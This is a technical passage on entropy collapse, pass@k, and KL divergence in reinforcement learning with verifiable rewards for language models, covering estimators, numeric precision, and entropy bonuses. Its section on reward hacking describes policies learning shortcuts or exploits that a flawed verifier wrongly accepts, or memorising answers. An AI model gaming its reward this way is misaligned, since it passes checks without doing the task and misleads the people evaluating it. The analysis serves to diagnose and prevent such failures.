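Jin and colleagues tested whether accuracy can rise without a lasting drop in entropy. They added an entropy bonus that switched on only when entropy fell below its starting value of 0.366. Entropy dropped at first, then recovered and fluctuated around that value. Accuracy on AIME 2024 kept rising and ended at 34.0 percent, compared with 31.4 percent for the same training without the bonus. So a policy can improve while its entropy stays near the starting value, at least when the training objective keeps it there.

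Final entropy was also a poor guide to which run was best. Across 17 training variants of the same model, final entropy ranged from 0.015 to 0.884, while average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks ranged only from 42.2 to 45.5 percent. The two most accurate runs had final entropies of 0.017 and 0.309.

Jin and colleagues also calculated the correlation between entropy and benchmark scores during training. A correlation of −1 would mean that scores rose in exact proportion to the fall in entropy, and 0 would mean no linear relationship.

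| Benchmark | Correlation with accuracy | Correlation with pass@64 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | −0.23 | −0.10 |
| AIME 2025 | −0.29 | 0.10 |
| MATH500 | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| AMC 2023 | −0.19 | 0.42 |
| Minerva Math | −0.08 | 0.39 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | −0.80 | −0.72 |
| IF-Eval (instruction following) | 0.67 | −0.62 |

Entropy had little linear correlation with mathematics accuracy, although the models were trained only on mathematics. Lower entropy correlated strongly with better programming scores, possibly because a single unlikely token can break a program. The coefficients for the two measures of instruction following have opposite signs and neither is small, although Jin and colleagues describe the relationship as fairly weak. An entropy value that looks good for one task may therefore look bad for another, or for another measure of the same task.

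Low entropy was more clearly linked to overconfidence. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave correct responses higher probabilities per token than incorrect ones. After GRPO, both probabilities had risen and the gap had narrowed, so the model's confidence became a weaker indicator of whether it was right. Jin and colleagues compared ordinary GRPO with two runs that rewarded entropy and one that penalised it, and found that models with lower entropy were more overconfident. Overconfidence matters to anyone who uses the model's probabilities to decide which answers to trust, even if accuracy has not fallen.

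### Token entropy, answer entropy and variety of solutions

Responses can differ in their wording, their final answers or their methods, and each kind of variety needs its own measure. Token entropy tracks variety in wording fairly well. In the same four runs, it had an average correlation of 0.87 with a measure of how rarely responses repeated short word sequences.

Answer entropy describes the spread of final answers. To compute it, Wu, Xuan and colleagues sampled 32 responses to each question and extracted the answers. If a share $p_j$ of the responses gives answer $j$, answer entropy is

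$$H_{\text{answer}} = -\sum_j p_j \ln p_j$$

If 16 of 32 responses give one answer and two other answers get 8 each, the entropy of the answers is 1.04 nats. If all 32 agree, it is zero, whether or not the answer is right.

One study compared five models trained with RLVR with the models they were trained from. It measured accuracy as the average over 32 samples on five mathematics benchmarks.

| Trained model | Accuracy before and after (%) | Token entropy | Answer entropy |
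|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B | 54.5 → 65.4 | 0.44 → 0.52 | 1.30 → 0.66 |
| AceReason-7B | 69.2 → 75.2 | 0.37 → 0.23 | 0.75 → 0.50 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 69.2 → 74.7 | 0.37 → 0.16 | 0.75 → 0.54 |
| AceReason-14B | 75.4 → 79.6 | 0.33 → 0.14 | 0.54 → 0.38 |
| DAPO-32B | 43.0 → 61.3 | 0.18 → 0.29 | 1.61 → 0.61 |

Answers converged in every case, but token entropy rose in two of them, ProRL-1.5B and DAPO-32B. Response length doesn't explain the rise, because ProRL-1.5B's responses became shorter and DAPO-32B's became longer. A policy can write its solutions in more ways and still reach the same answer.

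Answer entropy can also be higher where token entropy is lower. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) gives both measures for a model trained with GSPO, an algorithm related to GRPO. Token entropy was 0.087 on one benchmark and 0.065 on another, while answer entropy was 1.64 on the first and 4.88 on the second. Small uncertainties add up over a long response, since 1,000 tokens at 0.065 nats each come to 65 nats.

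Answer entropy can fall even when the policy is not finding the right answers. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) measures answer entropy over 256 responses per question for two small Qwen2.5 models. Entropy fell at every level of difficulty, including on questions that the base model almost never solved. On hard questions, the trained models often settled on a wrong answer, which made an occasional correct one even less likely.

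Responses that reach the same correct answer can use different methods. Yu, Li and Wu sorted valid correct responses by their main solution strategy, and people checked the sorting. They then calculated an effective number of strategies by taking the exponential of the entropy of the strategy shares. Two equally common strategies count as 2, while two strategies with shares of 90 and 10 percent count as 1.38. They trained Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B with each of six algorithms. In all 12 runs, the trained model had a lower effective number than its base model, retaining between 83.7 and 99.9 percent of it. For one run that later broke down, they used an earlier checkpoint.

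GTPO, an algorithm designed to control entropy, kept the fewest strategies at the smaller model size. Its token entropy fell close to zero early in training at both sizes, yet single-attempt accuracy on MATH500 rose from 48.6 to 61.0 percent for the smaller model and from 36.0 to 71.0 percent for the larger. Pass@64, which counts a problem as solved if any of 64 attempts succeeds, fell from 92.8 to 85.6 percent for the smaller model and from 94.8 to 89.6 percent for the larger. Algorithms that retained more strategies generally had higher pass@64. Yu, Li and Wu treat this association as exploratory because they had one run per setting and only five or six trained models at each size.

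### When narrowing does harm

Pass@k helps distinguish a policy that has become more reliable from one that has lost solutions. Wu, Xuan and colleagues found both outcomes in the same model, ProRL-1.5B. On a hard graph-colouring task, it solved 96 percent of problems on the first attempt and its base model solved 12 percent, but both solved all of them within 2,048 attempts. Training had made solutions that the base model could already find much easier to sample, without losing any. On a task of counting animals' legs, ProRL-1.5B solved 28 percent on the first attempt and the base model 4 percent, but within 1,024 attempts the base model solved 40 percent and ProRL-1.5B only 30.

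Across all tasks, ProRL-1.5B solved 36 questions that its base model never solved within the sampling budget, but failed to solve 163 that the base model had solved. Its token entropy on mathematics benchmarks had gone up, so higher average entropy doesn't guarantee that a policy can still solve the same range of questions.

Extra training can increase such losses. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 epochs. Between epochs 5 and 20, success on the training problems rose from 68.7 to 77.1 percent, while validation accuracy stayed around 72 percent. On two harder benchmarks, pass@1 went from 37.3 to 37.7 percent, but pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6 percent.

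Their explanation starts from the probability of solving a problem at least once in $k$ independent attempts:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

If one rollout in eight succeeds and the true success rate $p$ is also 1/8, pass@256 is within about $10^{-15}$ of 1. Further updates on that problem can't raise it, but they can still concentrate the policy on the solutions it already prefers, and this effect spreads to other problems through the shared weights. The argument is weaker for rare successes. A problem with a true success rate of 1 percent has an 8 percent chance of producing at least one correct rollout in a group of eight, and its pass@256 is only 92 percent.

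Chen and colleagues tested the idea by updating the policy only on problems with no correct rollouts. (This needs a different rule from GRPO, which gives such groups zero advantage.) Pass@256 then rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. In ordinary training, the policy solved some problems that the base model could not solve in 256 attempts, but it failed on a larger number that the base model could solve. Pass@256 combines these gains and losses, so it can fall even when the policy has learned to solve new problems.

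Jin and colleagues saw a similar trade-off when they increased updates per batch from one to four, which deepened the entropy collapse. Training reward rose by about 0.1, but average accuracy on the mathematics benchmarks increased by less than a point, and pass@64 fell from 74.4 to 71.3 percent.

When k is very large, a model can find the right answer by guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 8,192 random guesses would almost certainly include the right one. Wu, Xuan and colleagues warn that verifiers may ignore flawed reasoning and that even rare false acceptances can affect results with this many samples. Some of the solutions a policy appears to lose may therefore have been lucky guesses.

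In *When Sharpening Becomes Collapse*, Fan, Han and colleagues (2026) define sharpening as moderate if no correct way of solving a problem becomes less likely, and excessive if any does. In the invented example below, a problem has two correct methods and six equally likely wrong ones.

| Policy | Method A | Method B | All wrong methods | Accuracy | Entropy over methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
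| Before training | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 40% | 1.97 |
| Moderate sharpening | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 95% | 0.84 |
| Excessive sharpening | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 80% | 1.05 |

The policy with the lowest entropy has kept both correct methods. Both trained policies are more accurate than before, so neither accuracy nor entropy shows that one of them has halved the probability of method B.

Finite sampling makes the policy likely to lose some correct methods. In Fan and colleagues' analysis, an update that raises the probability of the sampled correct methods must lower the probability of other outputs. When the policy is already confident in the sampled methods, some of that probability comes from unsampled correct methods. With unlimited samples and a KL penalty, the ideal solution would not suppress any correct method.

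Their definition is strict, since it counts the decline of a clumsy correct method as excessive even if the policy never needs that method. Yu, Li and Wu use the term "harmful collapse" only for a loss of strategies that coincides with lower pass@k at large k or worse results on unfamiliar problems. This test is more useful to someone running a training job because it requires a measurable drop in performance.

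### Which readings justify an alarm

A steep early fall in entropy or a low plateau is compatible with healthy learning if holdout accuracy is rising and pass@k is steady. Some loss of pass@k may be acceptable if the policy will give only one answer per question and single-attempt accuracy has improved.

The change in entropy since the start of a run is more informative than the absolute value, as long as the prompts and temperature stay the same. No fixed value signals danger, because models start at different levels. In Wu, Xuan and colleagues' comparison, the models' token entropies before RLVR ranged from 0.18 to 0.44. After RLVR, DAPO-32B's entropy was 0.29, higher than its own starting value but lower than DeepSeek-7B's 0.37 before RLVR.

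Near-zero entropy is more worrying when the policy still fails many training problems, because its rollouts then tend to repeat the same failures and provide no learning signal for GRPO. A continued fall also warrants an alarm when holdout accuracy has stopped rising and pass@k is declining, because the policy is then losing alternative solutions for no visible gain. If the answers on hard problems are converging as well, checking them for correctness will show whether the policy is converging on wrong ones.

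A run with high entropy can still be failing. Failed responses tend to have higher entropy, and too strong an entropy bonus can make entropy grow without limit, as happened late in one of Jin and colleagues' runs. Some breakdowns are easier to see in other measurements. In Yu, Li and Wu's run that broke down, the share of responses with a final answer in the required box fell from 95.2 to 1.0 percent as responses ran into the length limit, and accuracy dropped to almost zero. A policy that has memorised answers can also produce varied text, because it can surround a recalled answer with many different explanations.

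## Why can the KL to the reference blow up?

KL becomes very large when the policy favours text that the reference would almost never produce. A policy with low entropy may be close to its reference or very far from it, because entropy depends only on how concentrated the policy's choices are, not on how probable they were under the reference. The logged KL can also jump when the policy has barely moved, because it is an estimate and a few rare tokens can dominate it.

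### How KL relates to entropy

The logarithm in the definition of KL splits into two terms:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[-\ln \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\big] - H(\pi)$$

The surprisal of an output $y$ under the reference is $-\ln \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$, which is large when the reference gives $y$ a low probability. KL is therefore the average surprisal of the policy's outputs under the reference, minus the policy's entropy. If the policy gives three tokens probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the reference gives them 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, the average surprisal is 0.986 nats, the entropy is 0.802 and the KL is 0.184.

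When the policy puts all its probability on one token, its entropy is zero and the KL equals that token's surprisal under the reference. The KL is only 0.36 nats if the reference gives the token a probability of 0.7, but 13.8 nats if that probability is one in a million. In the table below, the reference gives token A a probability of 0.7, token B just under 0.3, and tokens C and D one in a million each.

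| Policy | Entropy | Average surprisal | KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the reference | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0 |
| Always A | 0 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Always C | 0 | 13.8 | 13.8 |
| C or D, equally often | 0.69 | 13.8 | 13.1 |

The last policy has more entropy than the reference and a very large KL to it. An entropy bonus can raise both entropy and KL if it moves probability onto tokens that make no sense in context.

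Small contributions to the KL at each token add up over a long response. The mathematics model that Jin and colleagues trained started with an average entropy of 0.3657 nats per token, so its own responses had roughly that average surprisal per token. If training made the policy always produce one typical 1,000-token response, the KL on that prompt would be about 366 nats, even though no single token was unusual. The KL would be lower if the policy always produced the reference's most probable response.

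### How much KL a task requires

Suppose the reference solves a prompt with probability $p$. The closest policy that always answers correctly keeps the reference's correct responses in their original proportions and drops the wrong ones. It gives each correct response the probability $\pi^*(y) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)/p$, so every log ratio is $\ln(1/p)$, and so is the KL. For any other policy that is always correct, replacing $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ by $p\,\pi^*$ gives

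$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \ln\frac{1}{p} + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The last term cannot be negative, so $\ln(1/p)$ is the minimum. If the reference is right 10 percent of the time, perfect accuracy needs only ln 10 = 2.3 nats for the whole response, however long it is. At 1 percent the minimum is 4.6 nats, and at one in 10,000 it is 9.2. Partial improvement costs less. Raising the success rate from $p$ to $q$ requires at least

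$$q\ln\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}$$

which comes to 1.36 nats for a rise from 10 to 80 percent.

Training with a KL penalty leads towards the same policy in the ideal case. Lambert derives the optimal policy for a penalty of weight β, which is the reference policy with each response's probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then normalised. With rewards $r$ of 0 and 1, the probabilities of all correct responses grow by the same factor. If the reference policy answers a prompt correctly 10 percent of the time, the optimal policy would do so 23 percent of the time with β = 1 and 76 percent with β = 0.3, approaching 100 percent as β approached zero. These figures assume a penalty on the KL of the whole response. GRPO averages over tokens and rescales the rewards, so the same β has a different effect.

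Real runs can easily exceed the minimum of 2.3 nats, which averages 0.0023 nats per token over 1,000 tokens. At that length, a policy that always answers correctly and has a KL of 0.05 nats per token has a total KL of 50 nats, nearly 48 more than necessary. The excess comes from changes that weren't needed for correctness, such as a new format, different wording or a preference for one of several good solutions. A large excess therefore doesn't prove that the policy is damaged.

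The total KL also depends on response length. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, write the KL of a response as the expected sum of the KLs at each position, over responses sampled from the policy. If responses double in length while the KL per token stays the same, the total doubles but the average doesn't change. Padding can lower the average without bringing the policy any closer to the reference. For example, a response with 10 nats over 500 tokens averages 0.02 nats per token, and adding 500 tokens on which the two models agree reduces that to 0.01.

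### Three ways to estimate KL

The exact KL at one position requires both models' probabilities for every token in the vocabulary. Training code often saves memory by using only the token that the policy sampled. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, defines three estimators from the ratio $r = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)/\pi(y)$:

$$k_1 = -\ln r \qquad k_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(\ln r)^2 \qquad k_3 = r - 1 - \ln r$$

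The average of k1 is the exact KL, but a single value is negative whenever the reference gives the token a higher probability than the policy does. k2 is never negative, but its average differs slightly from the KL. k3 adds $r-1$ to k1, which averages to zero under the policy, so the average of k3 is still the exact KL. k3 is also never negative, because $\ln r$ cannot exceed $r-1$.

| Token | Policy | Reference | k1 | k2 | k3 |
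|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.56 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| Second | 0.2 | 0.4 | −0.69 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| Third | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.69 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| Average under the policy | | | 0.184 | 0.182 | 0.184 |

Schulman compared the estimators on pairs of normal distributions. When the true KL was 0.005, the standard deviation was 20 times the true KL for k1 and 1.42 times for k2 and k3. When the true KL was 0.5, it was 2.0 times for k1 and 1.7 times for k3, and k2 was too high by 25 percent on average. The advantage of k3 over k1 therefore shrank as the distributions moved apart.

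Language models can produce much more extreme ratios. Suppose the policy samples a token that has probability 0.0001 under the policy and 0.5 under the reference. The ratio is 5,000, so k3 is 5,000 − 1 − 8.5, or about 4,990. In a 1,000-token response, this one token raises the average k3 by about 5 nats. But the policy samples such a token only about once in 10,000 draws, so it contributes only about 0.5 nats to the expected value.

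If only one other token is possible at that position, the true KL is 0.69 nats. The k3 estimate is too low, at 0.19, when the policy samples the common token, and far too high when it samples the rare one. The rare token also gives a k1 of −8.5, so the two estimators can move in opposite directions on the same batch.

*Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* notes that simple sampled estimates have high variance and can even be negative, and it introduces a Rao-Blackwellised estimator to address this problem. Rao-Blackwellisation replaces a random quantity with its expected value given what is already known. At one position, this means summing over the vocabulary instead of relying on the sampled token. In the example, the sum would give 0.69 every time.

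### When a KL penalty has the wrong gradient

A run can log KL correctly and still fail to restrain it. KL is an average over the policy's own responses, so changing the policy alters both the log ratios and how often each response occurs. Automatic differentiation of a sampled estimate accounts only for the change in the estimate itself. Tang and Munos work out what this omission does to each estimator:

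$$\mathbb{E}[\nabla k_1] = \mathbb{E}[\nabla \ln \pi] = 0$$

$$\mathbb{E}[\nabla k_2] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\ln\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\nabla\ln\pi\Big] = \nabla D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

$$\mathbb{E}[\nabla k_3] = \mathbb{E}\big[(1-r)\nabla\ln\pi\big] = \nabla D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$$

The k1 gradient averages to zero because probabilities sum to 1, so a k1 penalty in the loss adds noise but no average pull towards the reference. k2 has the right gradient even though its value is biased, while k3 penalises the KL with the two models swapped. When Tang and Munos minimised k1 in a small tabular problem, the KL rose, probably because the noise moved the parameters at random. Minimising k3 lowered the KL, but more slowly than using the correct gradient. They note that all of k3's restraining effect comes from the $r-1$ term, which Schulman added only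 to reduce variance.

Once the policy is nearly certain, the swapped KL can have a much larger gradient than the correct one. Suppose the policy gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9999 and 0.0001, and the reference gives each 0.5. The correct gradient on the first logit is 0.0009, so a penalty using it would hardly undo the collapse. The expected k3 gradient is 0.4999, more than 500 times as large. Almost all of it comes from the rare token, which is drawn on average once in 10,000 samples and has a multiplier $1-r$ of −4,999. Training would then alternate between long stretches with little pull toward the reference and occasional very large updates.

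*Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) reports gradient spikes of this kind with k3 and steady training with k2. Diffusion language models fill in many tokens at once instead of writing from left to right. The paper optimises whole sequences, so the log ratios add up over the sequence before k3 exponentiates them. If the reference favours a 1,000-token response by 0.01 nats per token, the sequence ratio is $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, while the ratio for each token is only 1.01.

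Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tested how the choice of estimator affects ordinary language models. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 mathematics problems, with one update per batch and penalty weights from 0.05 to 1. They also compared putting the penalty in the loss, where it is differentiated directly, as above, with putting it in the reward, where it is a plain number subtracted from the response's score. With the penalty in the reward, the policy gradient makes heavily penalised responses less likely.

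| Estimator and position | Expected gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | Correct | Stable |
| k1 in the loss | Zero | Unstable at some weights |
| k3 in the reward | Biased | Partial or complete collapse at every weight |
| k3 in the loss | Swapped KL at each token | Stable |

The collapse with k3 in the reward can be explained for a single token choice, where the expected gradient is that of the correct KL minus that of the swapped KL. The penalty therefore partly rewards distance from the reference. In the three-token example, the gradient on the first logit is 0.263 for the correct KL and 0.300 for the swapped KL. The difference is −0.037, so minimising the penalty raises the logit of a token that the policy already favours more than the reference does.

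With k1 in the loss, Llama was unstable at every weight except 0.1. Qwen was unstable at some weights with one update per batch and collapsed at every weight with four. With one update per batch, the k1 term's gradient averages zero, so Shah and colleagues suspect that the variance it adds caused the instability.

Among the stable options, k1 in the reward gave better results than k3 in the loss, the usual choice in GRPO. At a penalty weight of 0.05, Qwen scored 64.0 percent with k1 and 61.3 percent with k3 on the MATH500 benchmark, and 64.7 and 52.5 percent respectively on college biology, which was outside its training data. Llama gained 6.2 points on MATH500 but only 0.9 on biology. Accuracy fell as the penalty weight rose, so these runs support using a correct gradient but do not show that a penalty improves accuracy. Shah and colleagues plot accuracy during training, which shows instability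 but not how far KL rose.

A token can lead to contexts in which the policy and reference disagree strongly. As Tang and Munos point out, a loss computed token by token ignores this later disagreement, even if its gradient at each token is correct. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) reports that the gradients of all three estimators also become biased when the responses come from an earlier policy, although k2's bias is generally the smallest.

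### How small updates become a large drift

Removing the KL penalty allows unlimited drift but doesn't cause it. The policy continues to drift only if updates keep pushing it in the same direction, either because rewards favour outputs that were improbable under the reference or because errors in the updates accumulate. For example, if a verifier accepts only a string with a reference probability of one in a billion, any policy that always satisfies it has a KL of at least 20.7 nats.

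The KL to the reference can become large through many small updates. Suppose a token starts with a probability of one in a million and each update raises its log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, by 0.1. Its probability never grows by more than about 11 percent in one update, which is within the usual clipping limit of 20 percent, and the KL between successive policies stays below about 0.0013 nats. After 200 updates, the token has a probability of 0.998 and the KL to the reference is 13.8 nats. The KLs of the 200 updates add up to less than 0.3 nats, because KL grows roughly with the square of a small change, so the KLs of successive updates don't add up to the KL of the total change.

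A log may therefore contain several divergences that measure different things:

| Comparison | What differs | What makes it grow |
|---|---|---|
| Current policy and reference | Weights now and weights before reinforcement learning | All the movement since the start |
| Current policy and sampling policy | Weights now and weights when the rollouts began | Large updates, many updates per batch, old rollouts |
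| Training engine and sampling engine | Software running nominally the same weights | Rounding and different orders of calculation |

Old rollouts are common in asynchronous training, where generation continues while the policy updates. Shah and colleagues trained two Qwen models with an asynchrony level of 10 and found that runs without a KL penalty became unstable. A penalty with a weight of only 0.005 stabilised them when k1 was used in the reward or k3 in the loss, but not when k1 was used in the loss or k3 in the reward. This supports the view that stale data contributes to instability, and shows that penalising drift from the reference can limit damage that begins with drift from the sampling policy.

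Long tasks make the problem worse. Lambert reports that in TMax, a recipe for training agents that work in a computer terminal, instabilities did not appear in tasks with fewer than five assistant turns and increased beyond ten. A small KL penalty made collapses less severe but lowered reward, so the final recipe left it out. He regards drift from the sampling policy, rather than from the starting model, as the main danger in this setting.

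### When two engines disagree about the same model

A fast sampling engine generates the rollouts, and a separate training engine computes the gradients. With the same weights, both should give a token the same probability, but they round intermediate results differently, so their probabilities differ slightly. The training engine computes its updates as if the rollouts came from its own distribution, which biases the gradient.

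*Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi, Liu et al., 2025) traces the mismatch to BF16, a 16-bit number format popular for training language models. BF16 covers a huge range of magnitudes but stores only 7 bits of fraction, so the next number it can represent after 1 is about 1.0078. FP16 also has 16 bits but uses 10 for the fraction, so its next number is about 1.00098. Rounding errors accumulate because each token depends on those before it, and some model designs amplify them. In a mixture-of-experts model, for example, each token passes through a few of many subnetworks, and a tiny rounding difference can change which ones.

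*Relax* (2026) reports that, for Qwen3-4B, the average absolute difference between the engines' log-probabilities was 0.0122 per token in BF16 and 0.0016 in FP16. The effect on a whole response depends on whether these differences cancel as well as on their average size. If a difference of 0.0122 had a random sign at every token, the total over 1,000 tokens would be roughly 0.4 nats, changing the response's probability by a factor of 1.5. If the differences all had the same sign, the total would be 12.2 nats and the factor about 200,000.

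Higher precision alone makes little difference to the model's accuracy. Qi, Liu and colleagues tested a 1.5-billion-parameter model on AIME 2024 without further training and got 29.9 percent in BF16, 30.9 in FP16 and 28.4 in the 32-bit format FP32. During reinforcement learning, however, they report steadier optimisation and higher reward with FP16 across several algorithms and model families. The *Relax* comparison only partly supports this, because FP16 reached positive reward after about 15 steps instead of 30, but the final rewards differed by less than 0.03.

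A gap can also open inside the training system, where the usual comparison between engines doesn't detect it. The optimiser keeps 32-bit master weights and sends a BF16 copy to the sampling engine. *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates* (Gao and Gao, 2026) shows that rounding to the nearest BF16 value erases most individual updates. Near a weight of 0.02, BF16 values are about 0.00012 apart. If each update moves the weight by 0.000001, the sampling engine's copy doesn't change until about 61 updates have accumulated in the same direction.

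In the runs with Qwen3-1.7B, only 0.4 to 0.5 percent of the served weights changed at each step, and the sampling policy lagged the optimiser by 50 to 150 steps. The usual check, which compares two calculations from the same rounded copy, showed a difference of about 0.01 nats per token. The difference between the master weights and the served copy grew to 0.10–0.16 nats per token on mathematics problems and about 0.45 on logic puzzles. A KL curve computed from the rounded copy would likewise not show how far the master weights have moved.

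Gao and Gao isolated the effect with a single update on 64 logic puzzles. Accuracy rose from 17 to 84 percent when the sampling engine used 32-bit weights. With the rounded copy, it was still 19 percent after three updates. On zebra puzzles, training with the rounded copy first raised accuracy to 57 percent, but accuracy then collapsed in every run, to an average of 33 percent. They then used a rounding rule whose errors average to zero and calculated the loss on the copy that had produced the rollouts. With these changes, three of four runs ended between 62 and 70 percent, but the fourth fell to 34 percent in its last 15 steps. Hidden lag therefore explains much of the collapse on this task, though possibly not all of it.

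### Why importance ratios misjudge an update

Clipping relies on the importance ratio, which is a poor measure of how far the whole distribution has moved. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares a rare token whose probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01 with a common token whose probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80.

| Token | Importance ratio | Inside 0.8–1.2? | Probability moved | KL from old to new |
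|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 100 | No | 0.0099 | 0.0095 |
| Common | 0.808 | Yes | 0.19 | 0.18 |

The KL column treats all other tokens as one group. Clipping blocks the change to the rare token and permits the change to the common one, which moves 19 times as much probability. The amount moved is closely related to total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. It also equals half the average of $|\rho-1|$ over tokens drawn from the sampling policy, where $\rho$ is the importance ratio. Clipping uses only one sample from that average, so the result depends heavily on which token the policy sampled.

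Rounding makes the ratios even less reliable for rare tokens. Qi, Zhou and colleagues found that, with identical weights in both engines, the ratios fluctuated widely at low probabilities although the probabilities differed little. A difference of 0.0001 between engines doubles a probability of 0.0001 but hardly changes one of 0.5.

To see which updates cause collapse, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve at least some of the time, so a stable algorithm should eventually reach full training reward. Two methods without a limit on policy change failed, and the gap between the engines grew before performance collapsed. Their method, Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization (DPPO), which limits the estimated divergence instead of the ratio, came close to full reward.

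The choice of probabilities from which the limit was measured also mattered. A method that clipped relative to probabilities recomputed by the training engine collapsed, even though it restricted updates. DPPO also collapsed when Qi, Zhou and colleagues changed it to use recomputed probabilities. Limiting drift from the recomputed policy doesn't account for the mismatch between the training engine and the engine that generated the responses.

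They then looked for the smallest change that would stabilise an unstable method. It was enough to ignore tokens in below-average responses once the update had lowered their probability by 0.5 or more. A looser threshold of 0.8 failed. Tokens past the 0.5 threshold never made up more than about 0.5 percent of updates. Removing these updates prevented the collapse, which is stronger evidence than a correlation, but the experiment covered only one small model and an artificially easy set of problems.

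Such updates can also produce a large KL to the reference. Suppose the reference gives a token probability 0.99 and all others together 0.01, and the policy's probability for that token falls to 0.4. The KL at this position is then at least 2.1 nats, almost as much as it takes over an entire response to raise accuracy from 10 to 100 percent. Entropy rises too, since the policy now spreads probability over alternatives. The published experiments on engine mismatch track reward and the gap between engines, so the claim that mismatch leads to a KL explosion is inferred from this mechanism rather than from measurements of KL.

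Mismatch between the training and sampling engines can inflate the logged KL more directly. Suppose a token has probability 0.0001 in the training engine, 0.01 in the sampling engine and 0.5 under the reference. The token is sampled 100 times as often as it would be under the training engine's probabilities, which raises its average contribution to the k3 estimate from 0.5 to 50 nats. The logged KL can therefore spike because the engines' probabilities differ, even if the policy has moved little from the reference.

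### Does rising KL mean reward hacking?

The association between KL and reward hacking comes from training with learned reward models. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton treated a large reward model as the true standard and trained policies against smaller models that imitated it. As KL grew, the score from the smaller model kept rising, while the score from the large model rose and then fell. A learned reward model is less reliable on text unlike its training data, so moving away from the starting policy can expose its errors.

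von Csefalvay (2025), in *The post-training instrument cluster*, carries the idea over to current practice. He tells engineers who see rewards climb without limit to suspect hacking and check KL, which he expects to be too high. He offers no measurements to support the link. He also warns that a KL penalty may not prevent hacking if the reward model occasionally makes enormous errors.

The argument is weaker for a verifier that gives only 0 or 1. The minimum KL for hacking depends on how often the reference already produced responses that exploit the gap, as these invented cases show:

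| What the policy learns to produce every time | Probability under the reference | Minimum KL |
|---|---|---|
| A common shortcut that the verifier wrongly accepts | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| A correct solution to a fairly hard problem | 0.1 | 2.3 |
| A correct solution to a very hard problem | 0.0001 | 9.2 |
| A bizarre exploit | 0.000001 | 13.8 |

An ordinary shortcut, such as testing for leap years by checking only whether the year divides by four, can need less KL than learning to solve the task properly. A bizarre exploit raises the KL more, but so does real progress on problems that the reference almost never solved. Memorised answers may barely raise the average KL. If the reference gives the right final answer a probability of one in 1,000 after some irrelevant reasoning, memorising that answer adds 6.9 nats at that position, or 0.007 nats per token averaged over 1,000 tokens.

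KL also rises in successful training, as in the run without a penalty that Lambert calls healthy. A rise in KL would be a warning of reward hacking only if KL rose further with a flawed verifier than with an accurate one at the same reward. Neither von Csefalvay nor Lambert reports such a comparison.

KL has better support as a measure of forgetting, the loss of skills the model had before training. Lambert cites work by Shenfeld and colleagues in which KL, measured on data from the new task, accounted for 96 percent of the variation in forgetting. They measured KL from the original model to the trained one, whereas training curves usually show it in the other direction. They also found that reinforcement learning tends to reach solutions close to the original model, which may explain why many runs without a KL penalty drift only moderately.

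## Which changes to training keep entropy and KL in range, and at what cost?

Several changes to training can stop entropy from collapsing, but none has raised accuracy in every research group's experiments. A KL penalty limits how far the policy drifts from the reference model, but a strong penalty also limits how well the policy can learn problems the reference model rarely solved.

### Adding a bonus for entropy

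An entropy bonus adds $\alpha H$ to the training objective, so the policy gains from being uncertain as well as from being right. Its gradient on the logit of token $v$ is

$$\alpha\,\frac{\partial H}{\partial z_v} = -\alpha\,\pi_v(\ln \pi_v + H)$$

For three tokens with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the entropy bonus's gradients on the logits are −0.31α, +0.16α and +0.15α. The bonus lowers the logit of the most likely token and raises the other two, regardless of which token is correct. It still applies when every rollout in a group earns the same reward. Xu and colleagues argue that the bonus can overwhelm the advantage signal because it doesn't depend on reward.

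The weight α is hard to set. In Jin and colleagues' runs, a weight of 0.001 eased the collapse, but 0.002 made entropy climb continuously in the later stages. Xu and colleagues used 0.01, and after about 400 steps both entropy and response length surged. Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was still higher than with plain GRPO (47.8 against 45.5 percent), but pass@32 on AIME 2024 fell from 59.8 to 50.1 percent, so the extra entropy did not help the policy find more solutions.

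The adaptive bonus is active only while entropy is below a target. Its weight grows by a small fixed amount at each step where entropy is below the target and shrinks by the same amount otherwise. Jin and colleagues' runs with targets of 0.2 and 0.366 ended with entropies of 0.197 and 0.309, respectively.

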